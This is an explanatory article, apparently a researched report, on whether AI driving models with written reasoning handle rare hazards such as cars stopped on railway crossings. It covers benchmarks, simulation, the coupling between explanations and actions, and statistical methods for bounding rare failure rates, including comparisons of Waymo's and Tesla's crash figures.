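If the car in the queue runs a model like this, its language model has probably learned that trains hit cars on crossings, and GPT-5 could have added the same point to the training labels. But that knowledge still has to pass through every step of the system before it can affect how the car drives.

The model could fail because its cameras miss the hazard. The version in the paper used two front-facing cameras, so if the car stopped several seconds ago, the rails underneath it may no longer appear in any image the model receives. NVIDIA's later Alpamayo 2 Super uses up to seven cameras, so its images should show the track running off to either side.

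The model's explanation is another weak point. In NVIDIA's timing test it was 40 tokens long, perhaps 30 words. "Stay stopped because the vehicle ahead has stopped" is short and true, and it would fit many training examples. A model could write it, get a good grade for its reasoning, and still miss the danger.

A model's path might also stay the same even if its explanation mentions the railway. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the copycat problem, in which a network learns to continue at its current speed because that predicts most ordinary driving well. For example, the car may brake too late when the one ahead slows down. A car stopped on the rails could have the opposite problem and fail to move off, because a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later.

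### Imagining a train

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. Given the observations so far and an action $a_t$, it generates a possible next observation:

$$o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_t).$$

Software can repeat this step to generate several possible futures for staying, advancing or reversing, then choose the action whose futures contain the least harm. This suits the track scene because a generated future can include a train that the cameras have not yet recorded.

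Whether the software anticipates a train depends largely on how far ahead it looks. On a line with ten trains an hour and no signals, a train arrives in only about 1.7% of six-second periods. If the software generates 20 six-second futures in which the vehicle stays on the tracks, there is a 72% chance that none of them contains a train, even if the world model is perfect. At a crossing with working signals that are dark, a perfect model should generate no trains at all, because the lights would come on at least 20 seconds before one arrived. The software would correctly conclude that staying is safe for the next six seconds, but it would not have considered what happens after that.

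If the queue won't move for a minute, the sampled futures need to be a minute long. On the line without signals, about 15% of them would then contain a train, so 20 samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one. But traffic is hard to predict accurately a minute ahead. A fixed penalty for standing on rails achieves the same result with much less computation, provided the software recognises the rails.

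Waymo uses its world model as a simulator to develop and test its cars. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and adapted it to produce camera and lidar data. The company says the model can simulate extremely rare events, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes a Waymo statement that the model lets the company explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

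Simulation could be very useful for railways, because nobody can practise near misses with real trains. Engineers could vary the queue of traffic, the crossing gates and the train thousands of times. They would still have to think of the situation first, and the simulated train would have to behave like a real one. A generator trained on videos could produce a freight train that looks convincing but stops in 100 metres, which is unrealistically short.

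Martechvibe notes that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark comparisons or independent validation. The incidents at crossings in Austin and San Diego both happened after the announcement. Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated similar crossings or whether the cars had learned from such simulations, so the incidents don't show that the simulator failed.

### How much does reasoning improve the driving?

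*Alpamayo-R1* has the cleanest comparison, because NVIDIA trained two versions of the same small model on the same recordings, one with written explanations and one without. In the first test, the models only predicted paths for recorded drives. Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Reasoning reduced this error by about 12% on challenging scenes, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, and by about 5% on more ordinary scenes.

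The larger gain on the harder scenes is consistent with reasoning helping in rare cases. But scoring only the closest of six paths understates both models' errors, because a car has to choose one path. In another of the paper's tests, which scored only the most likely path, the average error was about two metres.

NVIDIA then had the models drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real recordings in 3D.

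| Result in simulation | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres, excluding encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The first row is fairly good evidence that reasoning helped. The second is not, because the difference is only one percentage point, which is less than one of the 75 scenes and much smaller than the margins of error. The paper's abstract presents this difference as a 25% reduction in close encounters.

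The simulation also couldn't have rewarded an escape like the one in San Diego. NVIDIA left out any event in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the images become unreliable there. A car that reversed ten metres off a railway when the human driver stayed put would exceed that limit. Other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did.

There is much less evidence from real roads. NVIDIA put the model in a test car and says the car drove through complex urban scenes without human intervention. The paper doesn't give the distance, the number of drives or a comparison with the version without reasoning.

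Reasoning also takes time. On a powerful graphics card, the model needed 99 milliseconds to get from image to path, compared with 29 without the explanation. At 79 mph, a train covers about 2.5 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving, warns that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. This is a serious problem when a child runs into the road, but much less of one when a car is stopped at a crossing with dark signals and could reason for several seconds.

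### Newer and larger models

NVIDIA designed the first Alpamayo model as a teacher model that developers could use to train smaller ones, not to run in customers' cars. By August 2026, the family also included Alpamayo 1.5 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, according to NVIDIA (2026).

Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with 10 billion for version 1.5. On 1,434 challenging recordings, the larger model reduced the closest-of-six error by half a centimetre, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. Its reasoning score on NVIDIA's own benchmark rose from 0.414 to 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. The improvement was larger on LingoQA, a test of answering questions about driving scenes, where the score rose from 74.2 to 79.2.

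In simulation, NVIDIA's largest driving model had an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for version 1.5. The ranges overlap, so the larger model may not drive better in these scenes. If NVIDIA still defines the score as it did in the earlier paper, the larger model drives about 1.5 kilometres between incidents. That would be very poor on an ordinary street, but these scenes are deliberately difficult, and the simulator may cause some of the failures.

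The model intended for cars is Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has two billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that training the model in simulation improved its simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version not trained this way. The post's AI-generated summary gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from image to path on NVIDIA's in-car computer.

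Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computation by writing out its reasoning only when needed. A short queue on a crossing may look too ordinary to trigger that reasoning, just as it may look too ordinary for a novelty detector that decides when to consult a language model.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Researchers can also compare models on *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that frequency refers to driving time, such a situation takes up at most about one second per hour. The dataset's score is based on which paths human raters preferred. This is better than measuring the distance from one driver's path, because a rare situation may have several good solutions.

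*Alpamayo-R1* cites the results of a 2025 competition on this dataset as evidence that reasoning helps. The winner, Poutine, was a reasoning model also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Its win shows that a reasoning model can do well on rare scenes, but reasoning may not explain the win, since the entries presumably differed in many other ways.

The segments average about 11 seconds, and no car moves in response to the model's choices. A segment of that length could show a car stopping on a railway, but not the full 20 seconds between the lights first flashing and the train arriving.

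### Does the explanation steer the car?

An explanation is good evidence about a car's behaviour only if it helps to produce that behaviour. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the explanation while keeping the images the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and let the model compute a new path. Any change of wording can disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

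$$\Delta = D(\text{edited}) - D(\text{paraphrased}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. They also blanked out the cameras, to find out how far the path moved when the model could see nothing. The table gives these distances in metres. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side that the explanation had named.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Explanation deleted | Cameras blanked | Ended on the stated side |
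|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few cases |

ORION's path barely changed in response to an explanation that called for the opposite manoeuvre, though its distances aren't strictly comparable with the others because they come from a different set of recordings. AutoVLA was affected more by removing the text than by changing its meaning.

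Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving, because even the largest effect was a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This seems a little harsh for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras is a very demanding standard for comparison, and the rewritten decision moved the end of that model's path by about two metres on average, which can be enough to affect whether a car's rear bumper is clear of a rail.

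In the last column, AutoVLA usually went the way its text described, although editing the text had little effect. The text and the path probably agreed because both came from the same images and driving instructions, without one causing the other. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to edits, but its own explanations predicted which side it took no better than chance.

The researchers measured direction by the side on which the path ended, which may explain part of that result. Alpamayo's explanations often describe small nudges, and a car that moves half a metre left while the road bends right will probably end up on the right. Even so, a passenger or an investigator who relied on those explanations would often be misled about where the car was going.

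Another benchmark, VLADriveBench, gave a more favourable result. It tests models in a driving simulator, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions there, while ORION's did not. The test compared each model's written reasoning about accelerating, slowing down or keeping speed with what the car did. Speed is more relevant than small sideways movements for a car on a railway.

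NVIDIA had already found that training can make a model's explanations match its driving less closely. When it rewarded *Alpamayo-R1* only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the score for agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the paths became slightly less accurate. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85. Adding a safety reward as well cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%.

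Rewarding a model when its reasoning and its path agree doesn't ensure that either matches what a good driver would do, though. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that is positive when a model's own reasoning makes it more confident in its own path. A model that writes "nothing is approaching, so stay" and then stays on the tracks is consistent but unsafe.

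### Do the models use the images?

A driving model can also score well by guessing. The car's speed and the route instruction often reveal what the car will do next, so the model may not need to use images of the road. In tests on DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, vision-language models often gave plausible answers about driving scenes even when the images were badly degraded or missing.

Manalu and colleagues describe a later study in which Song and colleagues trained their own driving models with and without various inputs. The models still planned well without images or written reasoning, but planned worse without the information supplied as text. Song and colleagues suggested that the reasoning was a by-product and did not cause the plan.

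The four models in the table use their cameras, since blanking them moved the paths by two to three metres on average. For three of the models, the researchers also edited the video to remove an object cited in the model's explanation, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations never cited the missing object. This is encouraging, because a model that was only guessing would probably have kept citing it. However, the new path did not always match the new explanation.

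A model can respond to a truck that disappears and still not recognise that a train could come along an empty railway. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this problem by sorting the visible things in a scene into three groups. An active object, such as a green light, is affecting the car now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, isn't affecting the car yet but soon could. A distractor, such as a parked van well out of the way, is irrelevant.

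Thirteen models were asked 7,285 questions about such objects. The best, NVIDIA's general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. It scored about the same on dormant objects, at 70.2%.

Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9%, and 30.7% on dormant objects, both below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores probably understate what the model understands, because Chembu and colleagues counted any answer their program could not read as wrong, and Alpamayo-1.5 was built mainly to write driving explanations, not to answer yes-or-no questions. But in the same paper, Cosmos-Reason-2, which shares its underlying language model, scored almost 34 percentage points higher. Training a general model to drive may remove at least some of its knowledge, or its ability to express it. Another driving model, OpenREAD, lost only about two points, so the loss isn't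 inevitable.

Correct answers and accurate paths were practically uncorrelated across the 13 models. With so few models, the data are still compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. Replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory text left its path unchanged, which conflicts with the results of Manalu and colleagues, but this was tested in only one scene.

Even this benchmark doesn't include the problem of the car in the queue. To qualify, a dormant object has to be visible and able to affect the car within half a second. A train 20 seconds away meets neither condition. A model could therefore get every question right and still be poor at anticipating trains.

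### Robots that handle objects

Robot arms use vision-language-action models too, and they are easier to test because researchers can change one thing on a table and repeat the task hundreds of times. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, includes jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Several models succeed in more than 90% of attempts.

Two benchmarks from 2025 show that robot models with high scores can fail when the test conditions change. *LIBERO-Plus* varied conditions such as the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's starting position, and found that modest changes could cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. *LIBERO-PRO* changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and reported that scores above 90% could fall to zero. Some models still reached for the usual place after the target object had been replaced, or carried on as before when the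 instruction was nonsense, apparently because they had memorised movements.

These results show that a high score can hide brittleness when the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. This also applies to driving benchmarks. The results don't describe the robots of late 2026, since newer models may have trained on more varied scenes.

The size of the drop on LIBERO doesn't predict how large a drop would be on streets. LIBERO's training set is tiny compared with the 80,000 hours of driving used to train *Alpamayo-R1*, and a driving model is trained on many camera positions and kinds of light. A tabletop task also leaves out most of what makes a crossing dangerous, since nothing approaches from out of view and the robot can usually stop without harm.

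A model's knowledge of physical safety needs to be tested separately. ASIMOV, a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can judge if an action would be dangerous, using material that includes hospital injury reports. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, the best result was 84.3% agreement with human judgements. A good score shows that a model can recognise a dangerous action from a description but, as with the driving models, it doesn't show that the model uses this knowledge to control movement.

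In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using its driving model, Alpamayo, for robot navigation. It says this can help robots take account of their task and surroundings as they move. A delivery robot that understood railways might avoid stopping on the tracks, although this would not have helped the robot in Miami if its hardware had failed.

### Are scale and reasoning closing the long tail?

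Evidence supports the optimistic view that reasoning helps models handle rare hazards. In NVIDIA's paper, reasoning helped most on the harder scenes, and a model with seven billion parameters made 11% smaller errors than one with half a billion. Language models also bring knowledge of situations that no fleet has recorded, which partly answers the old complaint that developers can never collect enough examples of rare events.

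But the gains from scale appear to be getting smaller. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments reduced path error by 13%, while increasing it again to two million reduced the error by less than 1%. NVIDIA kept the amount of training fixed, so the extra data might have helped more with longer training. Tripling the size of Alpamayo made almost no difference to its path error. Path error is also a poor measure of rare failures, because it is an average and rare failures have little effect on it.

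KE:SAI's results cast doubt on the claim that reasoning is essential. Its driving model plans a path without writing out any reasoning and has only 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as the first Alpamayo. It trained in less than a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. KE:SAI says the model outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. The comparison leaves out Alpamayo 2, and the small model can use points along the intended route, which could give it an advantage. Still, better training may provide much of the benefit that developers attribute to reasoning.

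There is some support for the pessimistic view that reasoning replaces old failures with new ones. A reasoning model can invent a cause, write a correct explanation but not drive accordingly, or decide that an ordinary-looking scene needs no thought. A simpler system can't fail in these ways, but it also lacks general knowledge of trains. The new failures are a problem only if they cause more harm than the ones they replace, and simulations so far suggest a small net improvement.

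Neither view has been tested well on railways. The headline scores of NVIDIA's models don't separate crossings from other difficult scenes, and most of the critical studies used Alpamayo-1.5 or older models, so their findings may not apply to Alpamayo 2. Researchers could fill part of this gap with the method of Manalu and colleagues, by taking recordings of cars waiting on a crossing, erasing the rails, signs and gates, and comparing the paths a model chooses with and without them. If the paths are the same, whatever the model has learned about trains is not affecting how it drives.

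## How can anyone tell whether rare failures are rare enough?

After one of its cars stopped inside a crossing gate in Austin, Waymo pointed to more than 300 similar crossings without a problem. A clean record is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a car fails at a task with probability $p$ each time, independently of the other times. The chance of no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5% as an upper bound on the failure rate:

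$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a car handles 300 rail crossings without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. A car that failed at one crossing in 100 would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure.

### What Waymo's two numbers are worth

The figure of 300 is ambiguous because BGR paraphrases Waymo. A "crossing" could be one trip over a railway or a place where a road meets one. If Waymo meant places, its cars may have driven over each many times, and the record would be much stronger.

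If it meant trips, the two late stops count as failures, and the rule of three, which requires a record with no failures, doesn't apply. For two failures in about 302 attempts, an exact calculation gives a 95% range for the failure rate of 0.08% to 2.4%, or about one in 1,250 to one in 42.

Waymo's claim of "millions" of safe crossings, which Land Line also quotes, gives a much tighter bound. If that means two million trips without a train strike, the bound on strikes is 1.5 per million trips. But if, for illustration, the lights started to flash late on one trip in 5,000, the two million trips would include only 400 tests of the situation in Austin.

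Both bounds also assume that the attempts are independent and that the system does not change. Three hundred trips over the same few crossings test the system less than 300 trips over different ones, and every software update makes the old record a little less relevant.

### Rare for a passenger, routine for a fleet

If a failure happens once in a million trips, someone who takes two trips a week for 50 years has about a 0.5% chance of ever experiencing it. But Waymo provides half a million trips a week, so it should expect this failure about once every two weeks.

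In February 2023, Waymo published results from its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). By June 2026, its cars were driving more than four million miles every week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A failure that occurs once in ten million miles had about a 10% chance of appearing in that first million. It would now appear about every two and a half weeks, even if the software were no worse.

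When Waymo paused freeway service in May, it said its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that volume, a 99.99% success rate means about one failure a day. The 10,000 figure combines city streets and freeways, so it can't show how well the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

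### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate was no higher, the fleet would have to drive

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

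without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling rides.

Fleets have since become large enough to change this. Waymo says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so they must have passed RAND's figure in early July. A fleet driving four million miles a week covers that distance in 69 weeks.

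RAND's 275 million miles would be enough proof only if there were no deaths, including in crashes that other drivers cause. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Human drivers' fatal crash rate also varies a lot by place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, where the national average overstates the risk by a factor of three. A fleet in a city like Boston would therefore need roughly three times RAND's mileage. In the same post, Waymo acknowledged that fatal crashes were still too rare for a direct comparison.

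RAND's calculation also combines deaths from all causes, so a fleet could pass the test by avoiding drunk driving and speeding, yet still handle railways worse than people do.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

To apply the rule of three, someone first has to define what counts as a failure. Engineers can count a kind of failure, such as late stops at gates, only once they know it happens. They can still estimate how much of the danger comes from kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

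Suppose a fleet has logged 200 problems at railway crossings. Of these, 120 involved queues, 45 involved late lights, 20 involved stuck gates and 8 involved railway workers giving hand signals. The remaining 7 were all different from one another. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next problem will be of an entirely new kind:

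$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{7}{200} = 3.5\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $N$ is the total number of problems.

To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the chance that any given problem is of kind $i$. The chance that kind $i$ is missing from the first $N$ problems and then turns up next is $p_i(1-p_i)^N$. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$ over all kinds. Dividing that sum by $N$ gives almost exactly the total chance that the next problem is of a new kind.

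Safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in 2018 that how much safer a fleet becomes by fixing the surprises it meets depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table illustrates his argument with two imaginary fleets. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, drives 300 million miles, and then fixes every kind of surprise it has met.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
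|---|---|---|
| How often each kind comes up | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds met in 300 million miles | 95% | 0.3% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 20 million | About 1 million |
| Good–Turing estimate before the fixes | 5% | 99.7% |

The first fleet becomes 20 times safer, while the second hardly improves even after its engineers fix some 300 separate problems. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail. The two fleets have the same accident record before the fixes, so only the Good–Turing estimate shows which one can improve if its engineers fix the problems they find.

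For real cars on railways, the public record is too thin for a good estimate. It contains eight incidents: the three main Waymo cases, a second late stop by a Waymo, the three Teslas and the Miami robot. If the San Diego car entered the tracks without room to leave, two kinds of incident have occurred only once each, and the estimate is 25%. If it made a wrong turn onto the tracks, only the Miami fault is unique, and the estimate falls to 12.5%. The estimate depends heavily on how someone classifies that one unexplained incident, and on which incidents bystanders happened to film.

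A company with complete logs could make a much better estimate, but it would have to account for its own repairs. If engineers fix each kind of problem as soon as it appears, few kinds will appear twice, and the estimate will be too high. They could correct for this by running the old software on new recordings and counting the failures it would have had. The estimate would still show only how often new kinds of problem appear, not how much harm they do. The company would also have to redo it in each new city, where the mix of problems may be different.

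### Testing a crossing on purpose

Companies can stage rare scenes on a test track or in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur. For example, a car could follow a van towards a gated railway crossing at 20 mph. The van stops with its rear 6 metres past the far rail, but the car needs 9.3 metres of free road there to be safely clear. The car passes if it waits before the gate.

One pass shows little, so engineers vary the free space, the speed, the light, the weather and when the signals start. Ten settings for each of these five features give 100,000 combinations. That is too many to run on a test track, so the result depends on which ones the engineers choose.

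*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes testing a driving system on a small representative set of cases. It uses 118 cases of 15 seconds each, records a pass or a fail for each one, and weights the results to estimate an accident rate for real driving. This avoids billions of miles of testing, but even if the cases were a random sample and the system passed all 118, its failure rate could still be as high as 2.5% by the rule of three. Any stronger claim relies on the cases and weights being right. A 15-second test that began when a crossing's warning signals started would also end before the train arrived if the crossing gave the minimum 20 seconds of warning.

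Simulation can estimate much smaller probabilities through importance sampling. Engineers make the dangerous scene far more common in the simulator than on the road, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate. If $f(x)$ is the frequency of scene $x$ on real roads and $g(x)$ is its frequency in the simulator, the estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

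where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the car fails in run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the van scene, with a train on the way, occurs in one of every 100,000 real crossings. The engineers put it in half of 1,000 simulated crossings, and in 10 of those 500 the car enters the crossing and gets stuck. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is one failure in five million crossings. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need to simulate about 50 million crossings to see ten failures.

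The estimate depends on the frequency the engineers assumed. If the van scene is really ten times as common, so are the failures it causes. The simulator may also model the braking or the camera images incorrectly. The worst error is to leave out a scene, such as a van rolling backwards towards the rails, because extra runs will never reveal it.

### Arguing that the car is safe

Two standards are meant to organise evidence of this kind. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, which older standards on faulty electronics don't cover. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. At first the van scene may be hazardous and unknown. It becomes known when somebody thinks of it or a car meets it, and it stops counting as hazardous once tests confirm that a design change works. Developers then have to argue that the remaining unknown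 hazards pose an acceptably small risk. The standard requires a search for such hazards, but it can't establish when developers have found enough of them.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. For the van scene, the main claim could be that a properly working car never stops on a railway. Supporting claims would be that the map includes every crossing, that the software measures free space accurately, and that the car leaves at once if another driver takes the space it was heading for. The evidence would include map audits, test results and simulations.

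A safety case can combine evidence that no single test supplies, but a persuasive argument can also hide weak assumptions. For example, a company might argue that the planner wrongly enters one crossing in 1,000 and a separate safety check misses one in 1,000 of those errors, so the car gets stuck once in a million crossings. But if 1% of the planner's errors come from a railway missing from the map, and the safety check uses the same map and so misses those errors too, the true rate is about ten times higher.

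UL 4600 therefore expects companies to keep measuring whether their claims hold on the road. At rail crossings, a company could count each time one of its cars stops less than 15 feet from a rail. Both stops that Waymo has acknowledged would have counted, although no train touched either car. Counting these stops is useful because they happen much more often than collisions. This approach still misses hazards that nobody has thought to measure.

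### How often do trains hit human drivers?

US railways recorded 2,264 collisions at grade crossings in 2024, with 263 deaths and 768 injuries, according to federal figures in Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025). A partial count for 2025, from early December, lists 1,656 collisions and 216 deaths. The Association of American Railroads describes crossing incidents in 2025 as essentially flat.

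There were 2,195 crossing collisions in 2023, when Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, according to a safety group quoted in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. That is a human rate of about one collision per 1.5 billion miles. The rate is crude because the mileage includes freeways, which rarely have crossings, and Waymo's cities may have more or fewer crossings than average. The federal count presumably also leaves out most street-running light rail.

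A fleet that collided with trains at the human rate would average about 0.2 train collisions over 270 million miles, and would have an 83% chance of having none. A fleet with three times that rate would still have a 57% chance of having none. No train hit a Waymo car in any of the incidents described earlier, but that is only weak evidence about how the cars compare with people at crossings.

Waymo would have to drive about 4.4 billion miles without a train collision to show with 95% confidence that its cars collide with trains no more often than human drivers do. At four million miles a week, this would take 21 years. Even at the human rate, a fleet of the present size would have a collision about every seven years, and a fleet ten times as large would have one every eight to nine months.

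Comparing near misses would be quicker, but there is no count of how often human drivers stop on the rails without being hit. Waymo's claim about school buses has a similar gap. Education Week (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, wrote that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that "our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". His evidence was that none of the incidents in Austin had led to a collision, but human drivers who pass a stopped bus rarely hit anyone either. A fair comparison would need the share of stopped buses that each group passes. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by then, but that is only the numerator of Waymo's share, without the number of stopped buses its cars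 encountered.

### What the crash comparisons show

The evidence on ordinary crashes is much better. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same counties and at the same hours. All of these researchers work with Waymo, though they took the crash data from reports the company must file with NHTSA. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), separated 11 types of crash.

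The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that peer review could still change. The researchers read the narrative of every reported crash of a Level 4 car and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The table also includes Waymo's latest figures, which the company announced without intervals.

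| Source | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any airbag deployed | 86% | 80% to 93% |
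| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Worth reporting to police | 68% | Not given here |
| Waymo | 270 million | Any injury | 82% | Not given |
| Waymo | 270 million | Serious or fatal injury | 95% | Not given |

The IIHS result is based on 64 driverless crashes. Given chance variation in that number, the reduction would be between about 59% and 75%. This range does not include any uncertainty about the researchers' judgements.

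Most of the gap between 68% and 82% may come from which human drivers each study compared with Waymo. IIHS used drivers across whole urban areas and at all hours. Waymo's cars spend more of their time in dense districts and late at night, when people crash more. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average. Adjusting the IIHS result by that factor would raise the reduction to between 77% and 81%. The two studies count different crashes, so this is only a rough check.

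The results also vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better brakes and airbags, but this explains very little of why they have fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

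Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for a useful comparison with human drivers on injury crashes. The precision of that comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group has had and how large the difference is, as Waymo explains on its safety page. Once the human group has driven about 100 million miles, adding trillions more barely makes it more precise. Shaun Kildare, research director of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, has called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" because Americans drive trillions of miles a year, according to The Verge Today. He is right about rarer events. By March 2026 Waymo's figures implied about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, against an expected 50. That difference is enough to show a large reduction, but three crashes are too few to show much about particular causes.

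There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets, but these comparisons exclude freeways, where California has since barred the cars. The crash counts also omit near misses, such as a car that stops on a railway and gets away without being hit.

Similar rates aren't available for other driverless companies, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show, for example, that rear-end crashes make up a larger share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, but not which group crashes more often.

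### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla has claimed large safety benefits for FSD, its supervised driver assistance. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk showed a chart with 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026 the senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), relies largely on an investigation by Reuters and makes four criticisms:

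- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group that includes many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on US roads, which are much older on average.
- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
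- Its cars send crash data automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may go uncounted.

The first criticism is the most serious because the flaw it describes could make a car look safer than average when it isn't. If crashes that need a tow are three times as common as crashes with an airbag deployment, a car as safe as the average would look three times safer. The second problem is avoidable, since the insurance study also compared Waymo with newer cars.

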